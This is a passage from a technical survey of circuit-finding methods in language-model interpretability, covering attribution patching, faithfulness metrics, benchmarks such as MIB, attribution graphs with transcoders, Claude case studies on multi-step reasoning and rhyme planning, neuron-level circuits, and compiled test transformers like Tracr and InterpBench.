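with the gradient taken at the clean activation. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so three passes replace more than 32,000 for GPT-2 small. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Attribution patching recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This was surprising because its estimates of patching effects were poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. Syed and colleagues warn that circuits found by people are imperfect, which makes them an unreliable standard for judging a search method.

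A gradient describes the slope at one point, so it misleads when the curve bends, and it gives a score of zero wherever the curve is flat. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with integrated gradients, averaging the slope at m points on the way from the corrupted input z′ to the clean input z:

score = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂e at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1 to m

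Five points were enough, so the method takes roughly five times as much compute as plain attribution patching, which is still very little. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were at least as faithful as those from the plain method. The largest gains came on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on the indirect object task, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits built from real patching scores passed 0.8.

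Hanna and colleagues also found that two circuits can share many components and still behave differently, so recovering most of the right components does not guarantee recovering the behaviour. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of 0.2 on the category task.

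### Components that can replace each other

Removing one component at a time can fail completely when two components do the same job. Suppose that a component computes

y = min(1, a + b)

from two inputs, and that a = b = 1. The sum is 2, so y is 1.

| Change | a + b | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Remove a | 1 | 1 |
| Remove b | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |

y depends entirely on the two inputs together, but removing either one alone changes nothing, which would suggest that neither matters. The gradients are also zero, because a slightly larger or smaller a keeps the sum above 1 and leaves y unchanged.

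ACDC and plain attribution patching both fail to find the full mechanism when either of two inputs, a or b, is enough to keep the output y at 1. If ACDC tests a first, it deletes a because y stays at 1. Removing b would then take y to 0, so ACDC keeps b. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism. Had ACDC started with b, it would have kept a instead, so two different circuits fit equally well. Plain attribution patching scores both inputs at zero. Conmy and colleagues confirmed the problem in a toy transformer with two heads feeding an OR gate, where ACDC found one head and a gradient-based method found neither.

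Integrated gradients do better here. As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, each has a slope of 1 until they reach 0.5 and a slope of 0 after that, so the average for each is 0.5. With five points, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and each input scores 0.4. Both would stay in the circuit, even though patching either one alone has no effect. This may help explain why, in Hanna and colleagues' results, integrated gradients often produced more faithful circuits than plain gradients, even though they didn't consistently estimate the true patching effects more accurately.

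Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The team named the eight most influential of these heads the backup name movers. The negative name movers also became less negative, and one of them began to favour the right answer. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Its cause is unclear, but the team guessed that dropout was responsible, because it switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages robustness to damage.

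Self-repair is harder to deal with than the min(1, a + b) case, where b always contributes to the sum but the cap hides its contribution. In self-repair, the backup heads change what they do after the ablation, so the experiment partly measures how the model responds to damage rather than how it normally works.

The completeness test is designed to catch components missing from a circuit. If a circuit contains only component b, removing b from both the circuit and the full model takes the circuit's output to 0, while the full model still gives 1. But a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible subsets, and a researcher can test only a few of them.

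Some searches for backups fail. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models of up to 4 billion parameters. After removing each circuit's edges, it searched the rest of the model for a replacement. The best one had a faithfulness of 0.0004. This is some evidence against large-scale redundancy, but it is limited because no second circuit could work if the deleted edges included one that every route depends on. Hanna and colleagues found such an edge in GPT-2 small. It runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP and was essential for high faithfulness on subject–verb agreement.

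### What a faithfulness score depends on

The 87% figure for the indirect object circuit depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. They mean-ablated whole heads and distinguished between token positions. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable choices. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100% when they kept token positions separate. Patching from corrupted prompts gave lower scores than mean ablation, although Hanna and colleagues had expected similar results. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a much higher figure than dividing the circuit's average by the full model's.

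These differences matter because researchers use such scores to decide what belongs in a circuit. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

The choice of ablation can change which edges belong in the correct circuit, even when the network's algorithm is known. In the transformer that computes the running fraction of x's, one edge runs from the input straight to the attention head, which uses it only for the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Patching from another prompt preserves it, because the positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge can be left out. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with patching, so their algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct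 circuit and to search for it, all three algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

They concluded that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". On the indirect object task, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include whatever determines that a name should come next. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to include the components that pick the name. On this view, scores that change with the ablation are measuring different things, and researchers should state which one they mean to measure.

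That reply doesn't cover the variation between prompts. With the procedure held fixed, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can match the model on average because its overshoots on some prompts cancel its shortfalls on others.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked how well published circuits meet the standards that the idea of a circuit implies. They applied three strict statistical tests:

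- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. The other four circuits were discovered in trained models. Two of these came from toy transformers. The one for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two from GPT-2 small, for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years, passed none. The researchers could delete about 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and about 50% of those in the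 later-years circuit with little or no loss of faithfulness.

These failures are less serious than they sound. For example, a circuit that always scored very slightly below the model would fail the equivalence test. Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, in which both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They describe the published circuits as "far from being random subnetworks". These results suggest that the circuits pick out parts of GPT-2 small that matter for these tasks, but don't separate them precisely from the rest of the model.

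### Benchmarks and recent methods

Another response to the problem of inconsistent measurements is to standardise them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB*, which fixes the corrupted version of every prompt so that all methods face the same task. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four language models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B and a fifth model trained to contain a known circuit. If m is the logit difference, faithfulness is

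f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

where the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 3, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 2, then f is 3/4.

*MIB* measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarises the results in two ways. The first is the area under the curve of f, which is larger when a method finds components that help the model answer correctly. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the circuits match the model, whether it does well or badly. A circuit with f = 1.2, perhaps because it lacks the negative heads, scores well on the first measure, but the extra 0.2 counts as error on the second. Earlier studies often confused the goals of finding helpful components and matching the model.

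Attribution methods and methods that use optimisation to learn which components to mask did best. A separate part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular concept. In that part, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons.

Much of the later progress has come from selecting edges more carefully after scoring them. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, rescored edges on resampled data to find those with consistent scores, then used integer programming to select the whole set instead of adding one edge at a time. Their circuits were more faithful than earlier ones on several of the MIB benchmark's tasks and models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers the competition they entered, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects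 were particularly effective.

Other work improves the scores themselves. Arora and colleagues replaced the gradients in *MIB*'s two best attribution methods with RelP, a different rule for passing credit backwards through the network, and found that it worked well for edges between large components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the curve bends. Large-scale tracing, including work on attribution graphs, has the same problem because it relies on similar approximations. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains a model's attribution scores instead of deriving them from gradients, and extends the benchmark from heads and whole MLPs to single neurons and autoencoder features. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that prunes GPT-2 small's edges. A single trained program found faithful circuits for twelve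 behaviours and for a thirteenth that it had not seen in training.

All these comparisons assume that a more faithful circuit is a better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of the same size from the same search method. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out behaviour. The more faithful circuit was usually better, but a search could still find a good circuit and reject it because of its score. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) therefore reports faithfulness under several kinds of ablation and checks whether the search returns the same circuit on resampled data.

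### What a selected circuit leaves unexplained

None of these methods shows what the selected components compute. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC automatically removes unneeded connections but leaves researchers to interpret the rest. For the indirect object circuit, researchers named the seven classes of attention heads using separate analyses, such as reading attention patterns, testing whether heads copy names, and building prompts that inverted one signal at a time. Haklay and colleagues give their explaining agent a circuit that has already been identified. They warn that a language model may reproduce published explanations from memory, including the one for the indirect object circuit.

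Importance scores alone can't replace interventions. When a and b are both 1, integrated gradients gives each a score of 0.5 whether y is min(1, a + b) or the average of a and b. The output is also 1 in both cases. But removing one input leaves min(1, a + b) at 1 and cuts the average to 0.5.

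## Graphs that trace influence on a single prompt

Researchers may know that two components matter without knowing what one passes to the other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracing this on one prompt at a time. The researchers, at Anthropic, which develops Claude, replace a model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret than neurons. They then calculate how much each active unit contributes to every later one. The result is an attribution graph, which maps influence from the words of the prompt to the model's next token.

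### A substitute for the MLPs

Sparse autoencoders leave a model's MLPs unchanged, so tracing influence from one set of features to the next still means going through thousands of neurons. A transcoder replaces the MLP's calculation. It takes the same input and learns to produce nearly the same output, using many features, only a few of which are active on any token.

Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x is the stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

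aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ · xₗ)

where E holds the features' input weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The substitute for the MLP's output at layer ℓ then adds up contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ · a₁ + D₂→ₗ · a₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ · aₗ

Each D holds the weights with which one layer's features write to another layer. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty for having many active features.

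Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but the model may well strengthen the signal layer by layer, in which case the simpler graph describes a different mechanism from the model's. The graph from ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph left out.

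The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features. Another transcoder, for an 18-layer research model, had 10 million. When this second transcoder replaced the research model's MLPs, the substitute model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident, but the substitute was still not accurate enough to study on its own.

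### How the edges are calculated

For each prompt, the team therefore builds a corrected version, the *local replacement model*:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record where each attention head looks and the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream.
2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
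3. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version, as a constant error term.

On that prompt, the local replacement model now has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation matches the curve at that point but can differ from it farther away.

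Freezing makes the edges simple to calculate. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own threshold, and everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the total strength of all the linear paths from s to t. Some paths run straight along the residual stream, like the virtual weights between neurons. Others pass through attention heads, and their strength depends on how much those heads attend to the source's token on this prompt. A single backward pass from the target, with gradients blocked at the MLPs, gives the edges from all its possible sources.

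A feature's activation before its threshold is applied is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature receives input from a "Dallas" feature with activation 3 and path strength 0.5. The edge between them is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If another feature contributes 0.9 and the error terms 0.6, the total is 3, so "Dallas" accounts for half of the activation and a fifth is unexplained. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that influence others but have no inputs. The other nodes are features, prompt tokens and the most likely output tokens.

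### Making the graph readable

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, the team measures each node's influence on the output along all possible routes. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, "Dallas" then supplies 0.5 of "Texas". If "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the output, this route gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, the influence over paths of every length is

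B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Dropping the nodes and edges with the least influence typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. In one example, the default setting left 55 nodes, but other pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Researchers then group similar nodes by hand into supernodes. When the 18-layer model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group" to "NDAG", three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's initial D mattered for the abbreviation, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Later labelling systems have tried to address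 this problem.

Supernodes and the simplified diagrams that the team publishes both depend on judgement. The diagrams often omit necessary but unsurprising features, such as those that mark a prompt as about arithmetic. The team did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could get there in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

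The graph contains the two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group and directly raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, with positive edges running directly from Dallas features to "Austin".

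These edges describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them by steering features in Claude itself. They finalized the feature labels and groups before measuring any effects. Pushing the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal activation weakened the Texas features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Doing the same to the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

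In the best test, the team swapped one state's features for another's. It identified a group of California features using a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. It then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test is much more specific than showing that disrupting the Texas features spoils the answer, because the team could use the proposed circuit to predict which new answer should appear. Similar swaps worked with other places, though those that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

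The swap is good evidence that Claude can use the state as an intermediate step. It doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that step and how much on the shortcut, because such strong steering may override the shortcut even if it normally contributes.

Some of the other effects are also less informative than they look, because the steering technique holds the model's MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer. Any effect on features before that layer agrees with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer, which don't have this problem.

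### Planning a rhyme

Another case concerned how Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" ran back through features active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Some of these features represented the sound of "it", and they activated others for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected Claude to improvise, writing most of the line before picking a word that both rhymed and made sense.

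If those features work as a plan, changing them at the line break should change the end of the line. The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" taken from another poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

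The plan also affects the words before the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help set up "a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features makes Claude write a different line that ends in "habit". Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks features for some words.

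Few people outside Anthropic could repeat this work, because Claude's weights are private. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested for planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without using transcoders. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, the researchers averaged its activations at the end of lines with each rhyme, subtracted the first rhyme's average from the second's, and added 1.5 times the difference to the residual stream at a single token. The next line then usually ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering.

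That alone doesn't establish planning. A model might process the first line as if it ended in a different sound and still choose the rhyming word only at the last moment. To check whether the words in between led towards the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match. All 23 models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line must have been leading towards it. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme in much the same way.

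A similar test with questions gives even clearer evidence. Steering the models at the end of a question, away from an answer like "eye" and toward one like "heart", made them write "a" more often and "an" less often, before they wrote the noun.

Planning was weaker in smaller models, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also reports. The location of the plan also varied between models. Steering on the last word of the first line affected all of them, but steering on the line break, where the plan appeared in Claude, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the information. Patching just those heads with their steered activations recovered 59% to 93% of the effect in four examples.

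### Errors, and prompts the method can't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does.

One cause of failure is the transcoder's error. Its reconstruction for Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 21.7% on a normalised scale, with 235 features active on an average token. Errors are larger on unusual text. When a user used scrambled capitals and spelling to ask Claude for malware, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could therefore see refusal-related features at the end but could not trace where they came from.

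A common measure of this problem is the replacement score, the share of the prompt's influence on the output that bypasses error nodes. In graphs of one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and a set of ordinary transcoders scored 0.37. Progress since then has been gradual. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary from layer to layer, which raised the replacement score on 100 prompts by 0.04 compared with a fixed number per layer.

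A high replacement score doesn't mean that the replacement model works like the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure of reconstruction, and separates this from whether the full replacement model makes the same predictions as the original. It also argues that a perturbation should have the same effect in both models.

Ameisen and colleagues had tested this in two ways. First, they compared one feature's influence on another, as calculated from the graph, with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72, which makes the graph a useful guide to which experiments to run. Second, they made the same change to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the differences grew considerably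 over further layers.

For 36 + 59, Claude's graph has one pathway for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. These results fit the division into two pathways, but they don't support this more detailed account of how the last digit is computed.

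The graphs also omit inactive features, though a model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being off. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out what suppressed those features, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", a method that works when someone already suspects what to look for.

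### Explaining where attention heads look

Frozen attention is a larger gap. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which shows that Claude said "Sally" because the name appeared before, but not why the heads attended to that word. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Claude picks option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but doesn't show how the model selected the right option. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this made their graphs essentially useless.

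Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. The score that a head at the current token q gives to an earlier token k depends on the residual stream at both:

score = x_qᵀ · W · x_k

Here W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. If sparse autoencoders rewrite each stream as a sum of features, with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ at the current token and bⱼ and vⱼ at the earlier one, the score becomes

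score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ · (uᵢᵀ · W · vⱼ) + terms for errors and constants

Each term pairs one property of the current token with one property of the earlier token, and the largest terms indicate why the head attended to the earlier token.

The researchers also needed to know which heads were responsible for each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they placed a sparse autoencoder at every layer. Each edge then spans only one layer and can be split into a contribution from each head. This approach meant giving up transcoders and the linear treatment of MLPs they allow, so the influence that passes through MLPs may be harder to interpret or more specific to the prompt.

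For Aunt Sally, they found two stages. First, some heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", marking it as an aunt's name. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test the second stage, they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from what a small group of heads could match against at "Sally", and changed nothing else. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

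In the multiple-choice case, the relevant heads tend to attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and this tendency is stronger when the context calls for choosing an option. Anthropic's team had guessed at something like this earlier but had no way to check it.

The method explains a head's score for each token separately. How much the head attends to a token depends on how that token's score compares with the others, so a full account would also explain why the other tokens scored lower. Researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. The examples also don't account for word order, which should matter if a text mentions two aunts.

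Another approach is to make the attention simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further so that most of its attention connections drop to zero. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of an average edge. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. However, the explanations describe the retrained model, which may not work as the original did.

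The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University instead replaces the attention layers, much as transcoders replace the MLPs. Its *complete replacement models* combine transcoders with a sparse substitute for attention called Lorsa, so the graph includes nodes for attention. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share features and graphs, lets anyone generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B (*Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*). The site also has a version of the Dallas graph with attention nodes. Lorsa can add errors of its own, so these graphs need the same tests against the original model.

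### One prompt at a time

Interpreting each graph takes skilled labour. Lindsey and colleagues write that an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up experiments can take longer. This is quick compared with starting a new research project, but each graph covers one token of one response, and a model handles an unlimited variety of prompts.

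Graphs from different prompts are difficult to combine because the same idea may correspond to different features on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder therefore reduces the error but can make recurring mechanisms harder to recognise.

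In May 2025, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open-weight models, which at least let more people share the work. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes annotating activations by hand for several days before trying another approach, which compares when a graph's features activate across related prompts. The rhyme research suggests using graphs to find hypotheses and simpler methods to test them. A graph of one couplet led to the idea that models plan ahead, and researchers then checked it with a much simpler test on hundreds of lines in 23 models.

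### Building the graph from neurons

These difficulties with transcoders would matter less if the original neurons worked as well. Ameisen and colleagues say their method also works with neurons, but in their comparisons neurons did much worse than either kind of transcoder. Arora and colleagues challenged the assumption behind using transcoders instead of neurons, that a circuit made of neurons would need far too many of them.

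Earlier comparisons often used an MLP's output, after the neurons' contributions have been mixed together in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, which made the neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, however, these circuits were still somewhat larger than those built from sparse autoencoder features.

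The second change, to the scoring method RelP, closed that gap. RelP belongs to a family of methods known as relevance propagation, which divide a model's output among its inputs by passing credit backwards one layer at a time. As in an attribution graph, it makes the model linear on one prompt by freezing attention patterns and rescaling factors. It also needs a rule for the neurons, since it has no transcoder to replace them. In Llama, a neuron takes two readings of the stream, g and u, and its activation is

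h = g · s(g) · u

where s(g) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with g. RelP freezes s(g) as well. This leaves a product of two inputs, which creates a problem of double counting. If g is 2 and u is 3, s(g) is about 0.88 and h is about 5.3. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 5.3 for g and another 5.3 for u, or twice the activation that there is to explain. RelP halves both, so that the credit adds up correctly.

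A neuron's score is then

score = (activation on the prompt − activation on the contrasting prompt) × gradient in the linear model

The contrasting prompt is like the corrupted one in activation patching. Researchers can also leave it out and use the plain activation, which lets them apply the method to ordinary text. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in these experiments. The team used the frozen model only to choose neurons, then tested them in the real model. The figure of about 200 neurons for agreement comes from those tests.

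Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They got the best results with edges that counted only direct influence, leaving out any that passed through other neurons.

They then repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions from Transluce were especially meaningful and sorted them by hand into six groups, which matched the categories found in Claude: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed Llama's top answer in the way the group's label implied. For instance, when they suppressed the Texas neurons, Llama answered with the capitals of other states.

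Scaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of the same form. By contrast, earlier work on GPT-2 XL found that patching single neurons never changed the model's behaviour in the way GPT-4's explanations of those neurons implied. Arora and colleagues chose their neuron because it had a high attribution score on the task, and they scaled its activation instead of swapping in a value from another prompt.

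The disagreement with Anthropic's comparison is smaller than it first appears. Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons above an activation threshold, while Arora and colleagues kept those with the most influence on the answer, which can include weakly active neurons. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* has since presented replacement models built directly from a layer's most active neurons, with small trained corrections, and its subtitle describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise".

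Neuron circuits therefore don't always have to be far larger than feature circuits, and using neurons leaves no reconstruction error. But a circuit of 200 polysemantic neurons may be harder to explain than a feature circuit of the same size. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the Dallas case, they explained 23 neurons and left the other 234 unexplained.

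## Tests on networks whose circuits are known or kept small

Researchers can't check whether a proposed circuit in an ordinary language model is correct, because nobody knows which algorithm the model learned. They have often compared proposed circuits with ones found by hand, but those can be wrong too. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small by replacing each component's output with its output on another prompt. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the circuit includes only attention heads, so a search method that correctly included this MLP would lose points for it.

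Researchers can avoid this problem by building a circuit into a network, so that they know the correct circuit before testing, or by training a network to use so few connections that a person can check a whole circuit.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. An instruction that works on each token separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages a value over them becomes an attention head.

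Their main example is the running fraction of x's, which served earlier to illustrate the difference between finding a circuit and explaining it. With the variables renamed, the program has three lines:

```
mark = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, mark)
```

The first line marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For every position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selection.

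| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can produce. It then converts each operation into an MLP or an attention head, assigns these to layers, and gives every variable its own part of the residual stream. Here, twelve of the stream's 14 dimensions describe the input, one holds the mark, and one holds the fraction.

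The MLP in the first layer writes a 1 into the mark's dimension wherever the token is an x. In the second layer, an attention head gives equally high scores to the current position and all earlier ones, so at position n each of them gets 1/n of its attention. If mᵢ is the mark at position i, the head writes

fraction at n = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n

The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing. The whole mechanism is explicit, so we can predict exactly how switching one mark should change the answers.

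Compiled transformers are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension, so a method might succeed on them only because they are tidy. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard such success as "a minimum bar".

They also tried to make the models more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream. The running-fraction model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. But a compressed sorting model no longer followed its program exactly, so the program couldn't serve as an exact answer key. The model still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each number's target position as a single quantity, while the program uses a separate dimension for each position.

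### Natural-looking weights around a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues dealt with this drift by training the circuit into the network directly. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified indirect object circuit. Each new transformer can have more attention heads than its program needs, and the researchers assign every step of the program to a particular component.

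The network has to give the right answers and respond to swaps as the program would. Suppose the input is "a a c c", for which every fraction is 0, and the researchers replace the output of the MLP that holds the marks with its output on "x a c x". The program would return 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 after this swap, so training penalises the network for returning anything else.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, stopped there. It left a loophole, because components with no assigned role could still help to compute the answer. The strict version also swaps the outputs of those components and penalises any change in the answer. Leaving out the weights given to each part, the quantity that training minimises is

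loss = error in the answers + error after swapping assigned components + error after swapping unassigned ones

The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. For the running fraction, the KL divergence between their distribution and that of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled version. The circuit also remained intact. Khan and colleagues based a benchmark for agents that explain networks on these models, and an agent they built swapped the first MLP's output between an x and another token. The normalised effect was about 0.97 in one direction and 0.99 in the other.

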